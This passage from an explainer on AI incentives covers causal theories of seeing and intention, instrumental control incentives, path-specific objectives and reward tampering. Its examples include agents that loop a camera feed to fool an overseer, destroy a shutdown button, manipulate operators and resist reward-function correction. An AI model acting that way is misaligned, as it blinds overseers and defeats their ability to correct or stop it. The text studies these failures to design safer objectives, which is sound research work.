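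In *Censored Vision* (1982), Bruce Le Catt, a pseudonym of Lewis's, defends the opposite verdict. Le Catt considers an intermediate stage, such as a signal halfway along the optic nerve. If the scene had been different, this signal would have been different. If the signal had been different but everything before it had stayed the same, the censor would already have been idle, and the experience would have been different too. Each stage therefore depends on the one before it, although the last does not depend on the first. Le Catt calls this stepwise dependence and counts it as seeing.

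The right verdict for an overseer depends on what else the overseer can observe. If the overseer sees only the image, Lewis's verdict is right, because the device guarantees a good image every night and the probability that the diamond is there stays at 0.6. If the overseer can also find out whether the device switched on, the signal's actual route becomes excellent evidence, because the diamond was there on every night when the image came through a working camera.

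### Getting what one wanted by accident

Donald Davidson proposed in the 1960s that people act intentionally when a desire and a belief that give them a reason for the action also cause it. In 1973 he described a problem for this view (quoted in Di Nucci 2013, *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused what they gave him a reason to do, but he did not let go intentionally.

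Philosophers call such a route a deviant causal chain, and the deviation can also occur after the agent has acted. Keil (2007), in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, retells Daniel Bennett's example of a man who shoots at his victim and misses. The shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man fired intentionally, but he did not intentionally kill his victim in this way.

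One repair is to require that events follow the agent's plan, as Alfred Mele and Paul Moser do in their definition of intentional action. The gunman planned to kill the victim with a bullet, not with pigs, so the killing doesn't meet this condition. Di Nucci replies that a new accident can satisfy a more detailed plan. If the gunman meant to kill by hitting the victim in the chest, the bullet might strike a bulletproof vest and knock the victim onto a knife. Adding detail to exclude the knife leaves room for another accident, and so on until the plan is more detailed than any people really make.

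Di Nucci also describes a shot that goes exactly as planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of the bullet halfway and steers it to the target. He thinks the gunman did not kill anybody. The plan condition can be too strict as well. Keil discusses a footballer whose shot brushes the goalkeeper's hand and changes direction slightly before going in. The deflection was not part of the plan, but the footballer still scored intentionally.

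A different repair requires sensitivity, much as Lewis did for sight. In John Bishop's version, if the agent had intended something different, their behaviour would have differed correspondingly. This gives the right result for the climber, whose nerves would have made him drop the rope even if he had intended to let go with one hand or to wait a minute.

The same test can give the wrong answer when we apply it to an action's results. Suppose the superhero would have steered the bullet wherever the gunman intended. The result is then perfectly sensitive to the intention, but on Di Nucci's view the gunman is still not the killer. A result can also be insensitive to the intention when the action is plainly intentional. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) discusses an example of Harry Frankfurt's in which Jones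 poisons Smith. Unknown to Jones, Black was ready to persuade him to shoot Smith if he did not use the poison. Smith would have died either way, but Jones still killed him intentionally.

Black has the same role as the censor. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a definition of causation that lets us hold some variables at their actual values. If we hold Black's inaction fixed, Smith would have lived if Jones had not poisoned him, so the poisoning is a cause of Smith's death. On this point, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner agree with Le Catt and not with Lewis.

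Frankfurt's own account of action relies on guidance. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. The driver is still guiding the car, because he is ready and able to intervene. The climber has no such control over his hands, and the gunman has none over the pigs.

But if the gunman had planned the stampede and fired to set off the pigs, it would be natural to say that he killed intentionally, even though he would have no more control over them than before. Di Nucci answers that people cannot intend what they believe they are unlikely to achieve, so a gunman who thought the plan unlikely to work would only be trying to kill. This answer does not cover a gunman who has good reason to expect the pigs to charge. Requiring control after the shot would also rule out intentional killing in ordinary shootings, because, as Keil remarks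 in criticising a related proposal, a bullet flies too fast for anyone to control once it has left the gun.

### Means and side effects

The climber and the gunman get a result they wanted, but in a way they did not choose. We can also ask which results of a deliberate action the agent intended. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. To test whether he intended a result, we imagine that it would happen whatever he did. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if the insurance money were coming anyway, but he would still light it if the car were going to burn anyway. He therefore intended to get the money, and the loss of the car was a side effect.

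Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already given a definition of this kind. Let U(a) be the agent's utility if it takes action a. Let U(a₀, X(a)) be its utility if it takes the alternative a₀ while X, a set of one or more variables, keeps the values it would have had under a. With a single alternative, the agent intends to affect the variables in X by doing a if

E[U(a)] ≤ E[U(a₀, X(a))],

and if no smaller part of X satisfies the same inequality. With several alternatives, the right-hand side uses the best of them.

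The right-hand side contains the same nested counterfactual as the natural indirect effect. If we subtract E[U(a₀)] from both sides, the inequality compares the total effect on utility with the natural indirect effect through X. An agent intends to affect X when the effect through X is at least as large as the total effect. In the vault, with doing nothing as the alternative, the looping agent therefore intends to affect the camera, and the guarding agent intends to affect the diamond.

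The condition about smaller sets excludes side effects from what an agent intends, while still allowing the agent to have several aims. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. If Louis wants only Rufus dead, he would not plant the bomb once Rufus's death was guaranteed, so Sibella's death is a side effect. If he values both deaths equally, he would still have a reason to plant it unless both were guaranteed, so he intends both.

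Which effects a person intends also depends on the alternatives, which serve as a baseline. Suppose a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. Compared with having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with another job that pays the same but would please his parents instead, he intends only to impress her, because he would have had the money anyway.

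The choice of variables matters too. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main one. On the side track it hits a man, whose body stops it before it reaches five other people. If the model has separate variables for the man being hit and the man dying, the person who diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the death. With a single variable for both, the person intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this consequence and conclude that intention depends on the model.

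Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome has a further problem, which Ward and colleagues illustrate with a program that recommends videos. The program gets its highest reward when a viewer falls asleep with the app still running, although nothing it does can cause this. The definition picks out the best possible outcome of a variable that the agent intends to affect, so it implies that the program intends people to watch only when they are asleep. Ward and colleagues instead hold an outcome fixed only in circumstances where it gave the agent a reason to act. They prove that an agent can then intend an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. The outcome must also lie on a path from the decision to the agent's utility, which is the graphical condition for an instrumental control incentive.

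They also propose guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent changes its behaviour, a test that requires no access to the agent's model. Other researchers had trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin, always placing the coin at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin was not its reason for running there. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course.

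The test is less reliable when the only way to guarantee an outcome is to announce it. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. GPT-4 more likely refused because the added sentence drew attention to what the text was about, but the test, taken at face value, implies that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach the user about explosives.

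An overseer cannot decide what to reward from an agent's intentions alone. Alice's car is destroyed even though Bob did not intend to destroy it. Similarly, an agent might light a lamp to keep thieves away without caring that the glare on the lens looks like a diamond, but the image would be just as untrustworthy as if the agent had intended the glare. The definition of intention is less helpful when the agent cares only about the reward. Guaranteeing either the diamond or the glare would then make lighting the lamp unnecessary, so the agent intends to affect both.

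### Why nobody lists the right paths in advance

Each of these accounts depends on how one thing would have varied with another. Dretske's thermometer would have shown a different number in a colder room, Lewis's viewer would have had a different experience if the scene had been different, and Bob would have left his garage alone if the money had been certain. None of the accounts lists permitted causal routes, and the reasons for this go beyond a lack of physiological detail.

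For sight, any list of acceptable mechanisms based on the eyes people have now would exclude prosthetic eyes that nobody has invented yet, however well they worked. For action, Davidson said only that the reasons must cause the action "in the right way", and he despaired of spelling this out. A complete account would be a strict law stating the conditions under which a given type of intentional action always follows. Davidson believed that no such laws connect beliefs and desires with behaviour, because too many things can interfere.

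Other philosophers hoped to leave the list to science, as Grice did for perception. Keil objects that nature contains no distinction between normal and deviant chains for scientists to discover. The nerves that make the climber's hands open are working normally. Keil compares the distinction to the one between a medicine's main effect and its side effects, which differ only in that nobody wants the side effects.

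Keil's own explanation is that plans have gaps. A plan leaves open most of what will happen when someone carries it out, just as a novel may leave open whether its heroine has a mole on her shoulder. The gunman never thought about pigs, so his plan didn't exclude them. He can say only afterwards that he didn't mean it to happen like that. To check such statements, Keil adopts Christoph Lumer's test of whether the agent would have gone ahead in the same way if he had known about the complication beforehand. The footballer, for example, would have taken the same shot.

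An overseer's instructions have gaps of the same kind, and so does the causal model of the vault. If a guard trips over a bucket and the noise frightens a thief away, the effect runs from A to D just as it does when a guard acts competently, and a score that counts this path gives full credit. To treat the two cases differently, someone would have to think of the difference and add a variable for it.

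Checking for dependence requires less foresight than listing paths. An overseer can take the diamond out of the vault and look at the image without knowing how the camera works or how anyone might tamper with it. If the camera's feed is looped, the image will still show a diamond. But this check won't expose the danger of a glass replica unless someone thinks of putting one in the vault.

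## Objectives that ignore effects through one channel

An overseer can catch a looped camera feed by taking the diamond out of the vault and checking whether the image changes, but only after the agent has looped it. A designer can act earlier by training the agent on an objective that it can't improve by looping the feed. The designer has to work out which variables the agent has a reason to influence, then exclude the unwanted ones from the agent's calculation without removing them from the world.

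### When influencing a variable pays

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by a swap. Take an optimal plan a*. Give the variable X the value it would have had under some other plan a, and leave the rest of a* in place. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal plan, some swap of this kind changes the expected utility:

E[U(a*, X(a))] ≠ E[U(a*)].

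In the vault, the only optimal plan is to loop the camera, which gives an expected reward of 1. If we keep this plan but set the camera to the condition it would be in had the agent done nothing, the camera works and the expected reward falls to 0.6. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the camera. It has none on the diamond, because a looped camera shows a diamond whether or not one is there. Sealing the camera makes guarding optimal and reverses these incentives. No plan can then change the camera, but the expected reward falls from 0.9 to 0.6 if we replace the diamond's fate with what it would have been without a guard.

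The graphical test is cruder because it checks only for a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. If there is no such path, either the decision can't change X or X can't change the utility, so the swap has no effect. If there is one, we can always find equations that create the incentive, for instance by making each variable on the path copy the one before it. The test doesn't measure how strong an incentive is.

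*MONA* (2025) uses the test to rule out incentives. In the graph for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, paths run from the current action to every later state and reward, so the agent may have an incentive to control any of them. The MONA method trains each action only on the immediate reward and an overseer's approval. This removes the paths to later rewards, so the agent has no incentive to set up a later state for the sake of its reward.

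The swap resembles the test for intention in reverse, because it removes the optimal plan's effect on X rather than adding that effect to an alternative plan. Carey (2024) proves in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that the same graphical test applies to both. Both also exclude side effects. If every optimal plan involves trampling a flower bed outside the vault, but the flowers don't affect the reward, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on the flowers.

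### Taylor and Olah's rule

A better goal doesn't necessarily remove an unwanted incentive. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an agent that has a correctly specified goal of human welfare and overseers who can override its actions. Destroying humanity would defeat the goal, but managing the few people who hold the override would barely reduce total human welfare. An agent that sees no value in being corrected might find this worthwhile.

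In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Taylor and Olah (2016) proposed keeping the agent's goal the same but changing how it evaluates actions. The agent should choose an action A to increase a quantity C, but ignore any effect A has on C through a channel B. For example, C could be the agent's reward signal and B the source code of the program that computes it.

The rule compares two distributions over actions, because the agent may randomise. It scores a candidate distribution d′ against the distribution d that the agent actually uses:

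v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], where A ~ d, B ~ P(B | do(A)), A′ ~ d′ and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B)).

The symbol ~ means "drawn from". The first action, A, determines only the state of the channel. An intervention sets the channel to that state, and the second action, A′, determines everything else about the outcome. A distribution d is optimal if no distribution d′ scores higher against d than d itself does.

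The definition is circular because the agent's own behaviour supplies the baseline, so the distribution d must be the best response to the channel that d produces. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such distribution exists.

In Taylor and Olah's example, an agent makes paperclips and has a shutdown button. Its utility is the number of paperclips if the button stays up, and favours shutting down if the button is down.

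| Action | Button afterwards | Utility if the button is down | Utility if the button is up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | up | 10 | 0 |
| Press the button, then shut down | down | 5 | 0 |
| Make 10 paperclips | down, because people press it | 0 | 10 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | up | 0 | 9 |

An ordinary agent would destroy the button, for a utility of 9. Under the rule, destroying the button is not optimal, because with the button up, making 10 paperclips scores higher. But making 10 paperclips puts the button down, and with the button down, making paperclips scores 0 and shutting down at once scores 10. Shutting down at once leaves the button up, so making paperclips scores higher again. Pressing the button is not optimal either, because with the button down it scores only 5, while shutting down directly scores 10.

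The only solution is to mix shutting down with making 10 paperclips. If the agent makes the paperclips with probability q, the button is down with probability q. Shutting down then scores 10q and making paperclips scores 10(1 − q), which are equal when q is one half. The rule gives this mixture a score of 5, but its real utility is always 0, because the button is up whenever the agent shuts down and down whenever it makes paperclips.

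In the vault example, with the camera as the channel, both guarding and looping the footage satisfy the rule. A guarding agent leaves the camera working, and with a working camera no other plan does better. If the agent always loops the footage, the camera is looped and every plan scores 1, so looping is as good as any other. The looping solution is fragile, because any chance of a working camera makes guarding better. But a designer who wants to exclude it has to take the camera's condition from somewhere other than the agent's own behaviour.

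*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests a change of this kind, with one distribution that the agent optimises and another that it leaves alone. A reply to the post points out that the second distribution may represent the channel poorly. For example, if the agent acts at random under that distribution, and people never press a random agent's button, the real agent would be sure that nobody will press its own button and would not check.

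A later comment described a second problem with conditioning on the button's state instead of intervening on it. The agent could enter a lottery and arrange to press the button if it loses. An unpressed button would then be evidence that the ticket won, so the agent's prospects given an unpressed button would look excellent, while the assumed probability of the button being unpressed would stay the same. Taylor and Olah's rule avoids this because setting the button by intervention gives no evidence about the ticket.

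The intervention has a cost of its own, which a reader of their post illustrated with a coin. The agent sees the coin land, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, somebody presses a button if and only if the coin landed heads. A paperclip is worth α if the button is down, a staple is worth β if it is up, and anything else is worth nothing. The agent can't influence the button, so it should simply make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But the rule draws the button's state without regard to the coin, so the score is

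½ × (α × P(paperclip) + β × P(staple)),

and the agent always makes whichever object is worth more. If α is 3 and β is 2, always making paperclips scores 1.5 and following the coin scores 1.25. Their real expected utilities are 1.5 and 2.5. An agent of this kind would likewise ignore signs that its operators were about to shut it down, when it ought to be winding up its work safely.

### Delicate parts of the world

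Farquhar and colleagues extend the idea to agents that act over many time steps, and describe the situations it suits. They divide the state of the world at each step into a robust part, S, and a delicate part, Z. A part is delicate if it is both "subtle", meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and "manipulable", meaning deliberate action on it can easily do harm.

A person's political beliefs are an example of a subtle state. There may be no ethical way to rank them, and even if there were, we might not trust an agent's designers to write the ranking down. A state can also be subtle because a reward for it would not work or would not be allowed. If the delicate part is the reward program itself, a penalty for altering it is unenforceable, since the altered program might not impose the penalty. A reward for moving a market price might amount to illegal market manipulation. Designers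 may also leave something out of the objective on purpose to keep roles separate, much as judges may have to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

The path-specific objective counts only the effect of an action on total reward that does not pass through Z. In the graph, this means cutting the arrows that lead from the agent's actions and from the robust state into later delicate states. Up to a constant, the agent then maximises

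U(a, Z(ā)),

which is the total reward if it takes action a now, while the delicate state develops as it would have done after a default action ā. The calculation also needs a policy for the agent's later actions. Since no path leads from the action to Z in the altered graph, an agent trained on this objective has no instrumental control incentive on Z.

The expression is a nested counterfactual, and experiments can't identify it over more than one time step, so Farquhar and colleagues compute it in simulation. In the coin example, the expression has an advantage over Taylor and Olah's rule. The chance terms are the same for both actions, so an agent that sees heads can work out that the button would also be down after the default action. It therefore makes a paperclip.

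Designers rarely know exactly what Z would have been, so they need a way to estimate it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three baselines.

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What it would become under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State | What a chosen rule predicts from the current state | Knowledge of how the delicate state tends to change |
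| Fixed state | Its current or initial value | A record of that value, and little natural change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and regard the other two as heuristics. Whichever baseline is used, the value filled in for Z must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being evaluated, or the incentive returns. In the extreme case, the designer fills in the value Z will actually take under the agent's own behaviour, and the result is ordinary reinforcement learning. The scheme includes several defences against reward tampering as special cases, such as judging future states by a frozen reward function or taking feedback on an action other than the one performed.

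### A person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the objective in a simple simulation where an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path is so slow that the agent earns a reward of only 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward but clears the path.

The person's position is the delicate state. The path-specific agent uses a fixed-state baseline, so while the person is on the path, the agent evaluates every plan as if the person will stay there. Barging therefore gains nothing, and the agent takes the long way round. The table also gives each agent's score with a penalty of 11 for barging, which the researchers used to judge the agents but not to train them.

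| Agent | Behaviour | Expected reward | With the barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with random errors | Usually takes the long path | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The agent in the last row had a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes barged by mistake. Judging by the gap between its two scores, this happened in about one run in twenty. Once the person was in the river, the agent treated this as the new fixed state and took the short path. Farquhar and colleagues consider this response often desirable, because the harm is already done and an agent that still took the long path would score lower even with the penalty. However, the only reason an agent trained this way has to avoid such an accident is that barging wastes a step.

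The researchers point out that a penalty would have been simpler here. The method is for cases where nobody can specify the penalty.

### Recommendations and drifting tastes

Preferences are such a case. Farquhar and colleagues' second experiment used a simulation that David Krueger and colleagues built in 2020, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The recommenders are small neural networks that choose articles for users and receive a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and visit more often. Users also become more interested in the topics they see, whether or not they click.

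Each recommender learns to predict what users will like, and every ten steps the best-scoring recommenders replace the worst. This replacement selects for recommenders whose users have become easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may earn loyalty by being good but should not try to change people's tastes. They then used baseline preferences instead of users' actual ones in the score that decides which recommenders survive.

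They tried all three baselines. The fixed-state version used the users' initial preferences, the policy version used the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and the state version assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step. Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed as fast as before, as intended. Accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer.

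But the drift continued. Even recommenders that chose articles at random caused some drift, because the simulated users grow more interested in anything they see. Good recommenders cause more, because they keep showing people topics they already like. Krueger and colleagues' own remedy, moving recommenders to different users at every step, had the same problem. It slowed learning and drift at first, but later made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger.

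### Harm without an incentive

Removing an incentive therefore protects a delicate state only if the state is also what Farquhar and colleagues call "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable but manipulable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, software that makes users type out a phrase before it deletes their files prevents accidental deletion but doesn't stop anyone who wants the files gone. Path-specific objectives suit systems that resist accidental harm but are vulnerable to deliberate manipulation.

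Nobody knows how to prove that a system is stable, though a single harmful accident proves that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues think stability may be a reasonable assumption for reward programs that can be isolated, or for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. In their example of where the assumption fails, the content that a user finds most interesting, given their present views, would also radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's views will show it anyway.

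Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, construct a similar failure for a version of Taylor's rule that concerns shutdown requests. The agent adds up its expected utilities when somebody forces the request to be "continue" and when somebody forces it to be "shut down", so it gains nothing by influencing which request it gets. It still has a reason to prepare for both, and so to avoid building other agents that would carry on after a shutdown. They prove that a suitable version will be safely under human control, but they must assume that an agent indifferent to the request leaves the operator able to make the right one.

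This assumption fails in their counterexample. An operator wants a shutdown half the time, and an agent that manipulates the operator may prevent the request. The agent is indifferent to the request, but it manipulates the operator because doing so raises its reward in another way. It obeys every request it gets, but the operator never makes some of the requests they needed to make. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, where 0 is neutral.

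Carey defines a separate concept, the "impact incentive", for effects of this sort. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than some threshold away from where a baseline policy would have left it. The graph allows such an incentive whenever the variable and the utility are both downstream of the decision, even if no path connects them. Cutting the path from a user's opinions to the reward therefore removes the instrumental control incentive, but an impact incentive is still possible. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) uses a broader notion of incentive for a related reason. The narrower notion would class some of the influence that optimisation produces as an accidental side effect.

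An impact measure, which penalises the agent for moving a variable away from its baseline, deals with side effects directly. It also gives the agent an instrumental control incentive on that variable, since the agent has to keep it in place. Carey thinks the choice between an impact measure and a path-specific objective depends on which harm we want to prevent. If we are worried that a recommender will manipulate people, a path-specific objective is enough, and users remain free to discover new interests. If outside propagandists are radicalising users and we want the recommender to counteract them, an impact measure is more suitable. But then somebody has to specify what the users' preferences ought to be, and Farquhar and colleagues introduced delicate states because this is hard to do.

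Whether an effect counts as a side effect can also depend on how we draw the graph. Carey credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with an example based on Q-learning, a method in which a system learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action and then picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the whole system as an agent that maximises reward, it has an instrumental control incentive on the next state of the world. If we instead treat only the part that picks the action as the agent, with the estimate as its utility, the next state is a side effect, because the estimate depends on the current state and the action. The system is the same in both descriptions, and its influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its reward.

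### The longsword and the mace

Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks it would get if its users still had their original opinions. In response, Armstrong and Gorman (2021) argue in *Counterfactual control incentives* that this may not even remove the recommender's incentive to change those opinions if it has to learn its causal model from data.

One example is a mobile game whose software chooses each new player's first opponent to maximize sales of expensive weapons. A newcomer who loses to a stronger player with an expensive weapon tends to think the weapon decided the match, and buys one. To keep the software from choosing opponents for this effect, the designers have it predict purchases as if the newcomer's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

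Suppose first that newcomers are choosing between a longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but is no better, and that they start out knowing this. Losing to the flashy sword would make them overrate it. But with their original ranking held fixed, the software predicts that they will buy the longsword whichever opponent they meet, so it has no reason to pick the opponent with the flashy sword.

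Suppose an expensive mace replaces the flashy sword. The mace is as good as the longsword, but players handle it differently, so a newcomer who faces it overrates it and also starts to learn how to use a mace.

| Opponent's weapon | Newcomer's ranking | Newcomer's skill | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Both equal | Sword | Longsword |
| Mace | Mace is better | Mace | Mace |
| Mace, with the ranking held fixed | Both equal | Mace | Never observed |

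No match supplies the last row, so the software has to predict it. The software could have learned either that purchases follow the ranking or that they follow skill, since both models fit the data perfectly. In the first case, it will predict a longsword, and the method will work. In the second, it will predict a mace and keep choosing opponents with maces.

With enough players, the missing combination would occasionally appear, but in unusual people. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who never notices how strong the weapons are and buys the mace because it is beautiful. The software would then base its treatment of everyone on this artist.

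In a comment on the post, Everitt and colleagues agreed that an agent without a control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. They had added "instrumental" to the incentive's name to make this clear. Armstrong replied that the danger was greater, because an agent could learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. This seems right for an agent that learns the wrong model of the two. The theorem about paths still holds for the graph the designers drew, but the agent's predictions follow a different graph.

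Another commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's post defended the method as a partial remedy, with the example of a recommender that chooses a sequence of five posts. Readers follow a link to a cat post half the time and otherwise leave. They follow a first link to a panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who follows it becomes so fond of pandas that they follow every later panda link. Five panda posts then get 2 clicks on average, against about 0.97 for five cat posts. With readers' opinions held fixed, the recommender estimates only about 0.66 clicks for the panda posts, so it chooses cats. If every available post changed people's opinions, however, no way of choosing among them would prevent that change.

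The same commenter suggested holding the newcomer's skill fixed along with the ranking. This would solve the problem in the mace example, but each further variable the designers hold fixed leaves the software less able to raise sales. The commenter noted that if the designers held enough variables fixed, it would be simpler to choose opponents at random.

### Losing honest influence as well

If an agent can only be useful by influencing someone, an objective that ignores that influence can make the agent useless. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) tested path-specific objectives on two small signalling games in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* and got opposite results in the two games.

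In the first game, a defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the defender's strength, and wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. With ordinary training, it learns to defend every time. The opponent then never attacks, and the defender averages 2.9, against 2.8 if it retreated when weak and was attacked. When the researchers removed the causal link from the defender's choice to the opponent's decision during training, bluffing no longer helped the defender avoid an attack, and it learned the honest policy of defending only when strong.

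In the second game, one agent sees a number and sends a signal to another, which bets on what the number is. The sender gains when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it would gain more from a particular wrong bet. The sender can affect its own utility only through the other agent's decision, so cutting the arrow removed its reason to tell the truth as well as its reason to lie. Every policy then scored the same, and the sender learned nothing.

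Sahbane and colleagues had more success with "shielding", which starts from a policy known to be honest and replaces it with a better-scoring one only if a program finds no deception in the new policy. This produced the best honest policy in both games. Shielding requires an honest policy to start from and a formal definition of deception. Their program also checked every possible situation, which would be hard outside a toy game.

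Path-specific objectives are still rarely used in practice. Carey, who helped develop them, suggested in 2024 that the main obstacle is the knowledge they require. To keep a recommender from manipulating its users, a designer has to know either how the recommender's causal model represents the manipulation or how the users' preferences would have developed without it. Most leading AI systems did not use explicit causal models, and any causal knowledge they had was spread over thousands or millions of numerical weights. Data on users' natural preferences can be expensive to collect, and the preferences cannot be observed directly. Carey cites work from 2022 that infers them from gradual shifts in what people click on, under assumptions about how opinions change.

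## Holding the reward function fixed

A recommender's designers can rarely say what a user's tastes would have been without it. The rule that scores an agent is usually easier to specify, because it is often a computer program that the designers can copy. If an agent could gain by changing the program, one remedy is to keep judging the agent by the original. But the original may contain mistakes that people need to correct, and when the rule represents what a person wants, those wants may change.

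### Tampering and gaming

In the vault, the overseer's program gives a reward of 1 for an image with a diamond. An agent with access to the program could make it give 1 for any image. AI researchers sometimes call this wireheading, after experiments in which an electrode stimulates the brain's pleasure centre. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner gave rats a button that did this, and the rats pressed it until they forgot to eat and sleep. Similarly, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score.

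Everitt and colleagues define reward function tampering in terms of the conditions designers rely on for the implemented reward function to match the intended one, or come to match it. For example, they rely on nobody editing the source code and on the feedback that trains the function reaching it. An agent tampers with the function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. Changing the function is therefore not always tampering, since a user's correction also changes it. An agent that avoids the correction is tampering, even though it leaves the program unchanged.

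An agent can also exploit a badly written reward function without changing it, which researchers call gaming. If the program rewarded the agent for the number of diamonds in the vault, the agent might cut the diamond in two. Holding the program fixed would only preserve the mistake. Looping the camera footage also leaves the program unchanged, but it corrupts the program's input.

Everitt and colleagues study tampering in a gridworld, a simple game on a small grid of squares. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

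R = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so Θ_diamond should be 1 and Θ_rock should be −1. The program starts with both signs reversed. The user stands just below the agent's starting square and corrects both numbers if the agent goes there. Two other squares represent the program's source code, and stepping on either flips the sign of one number. The designers require that the agent not walk around the user or step on the source code.

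An ordinary reinforcement learning agent breaks these conditions. Its best plan is to set both numbers to 1 and then gather rocks and diamonds alike. If S₂ is the state of the grid at the second step and Θ₂ is the pair of numbers then in force, the agent's first action can raise its reward along two paths:

```
A₁ → S₂ → R₂
A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂
```

The user benefits only from the path through the state of the grid, but nothing about the source-code squares marks them as special. Everitt and colleagues point out that the word "tampering" applies only once somebody has interpreted part of the environment as a reward function and said which conditions matter. Without that interpretation, flipping a sign is just a good move for the agent.

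### Judging the future by today's rule

Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. He solved it by having the agent judge possible futures by its current reward function. An ordinary agent at step k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t) over later steps t, so it scores each state with the reward function it will have at that step. Schmidhuber's agent instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k).

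Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. The present rule, Θ_k, is already settled when the agent acts, so the agent can't alter it. The arrow from Θ₂ to R₂ disappears. If the agent flips a sign, it gains nothing directly, because it still values rocks and diamonds by the old numbers.

A longer path remains, because the agent's later actions will follow whatever rule is in force by then:

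```
A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ ← Θ₁
```

An agent that allows for this when it plans has a reason to preserve its reward function, so that its later actions serve its present aims. In the gridworld, it stays off the source code, but it also avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. Holding the reward function fixed removes the incentive to wirehead but leaves an incentive to resist correction.

Everitt and colleagues describe another version, which plans as though it will choose all its later actions by its present rule, even though it won't. This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂ in the agent's planning, and with it every path to reward through Θ₂. The agent then has no instrumental control incentive on its future reward function, so it neither avoids the user nor touches the source code. The user happens to be on its route, so the agent is corrected and gathers diamonds. But because the agent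 is only indifferent to correction, it would have no reason to go to the user if the user stood in a far corner.

Unlike an indifferent agent, one that preserves its reward function also protects it from accidents, so which kind is better depends on the danger. The training method may determine which kind results, even if no one chose between them. SARSA, a standard learning algorithm, estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, including anything it does under a changed rule. Q-learning assumes that the agent will next take the action that now looks best. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some variants of SARSA may therefore preserve the reward function, while Q-learning may be indifferent to it.

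These results depend on the absence of certain arrows from the diagrams. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If other parties can read the function, the agent might rewrite it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The reward a function assigns to a state must also not depend on which reward function is in force at the time. For the agent that plans around later changes, the reward function must carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might alter it to learn something from the user's reaction.

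An agent can also accept corrections but still tamper with its reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way of converting a goal into one that leads an agent to accept updates. The agent receives its reward after it selects an action but before it carries the action out, so it gains nothing by using the action to change the goal or how anyone evaluates it. According to the paper, other reward functions can make an agent accept updates but still leave it a reason to tamper, because it can tamper without going through the channel that people use for updates.

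### A filter on what the agent learns

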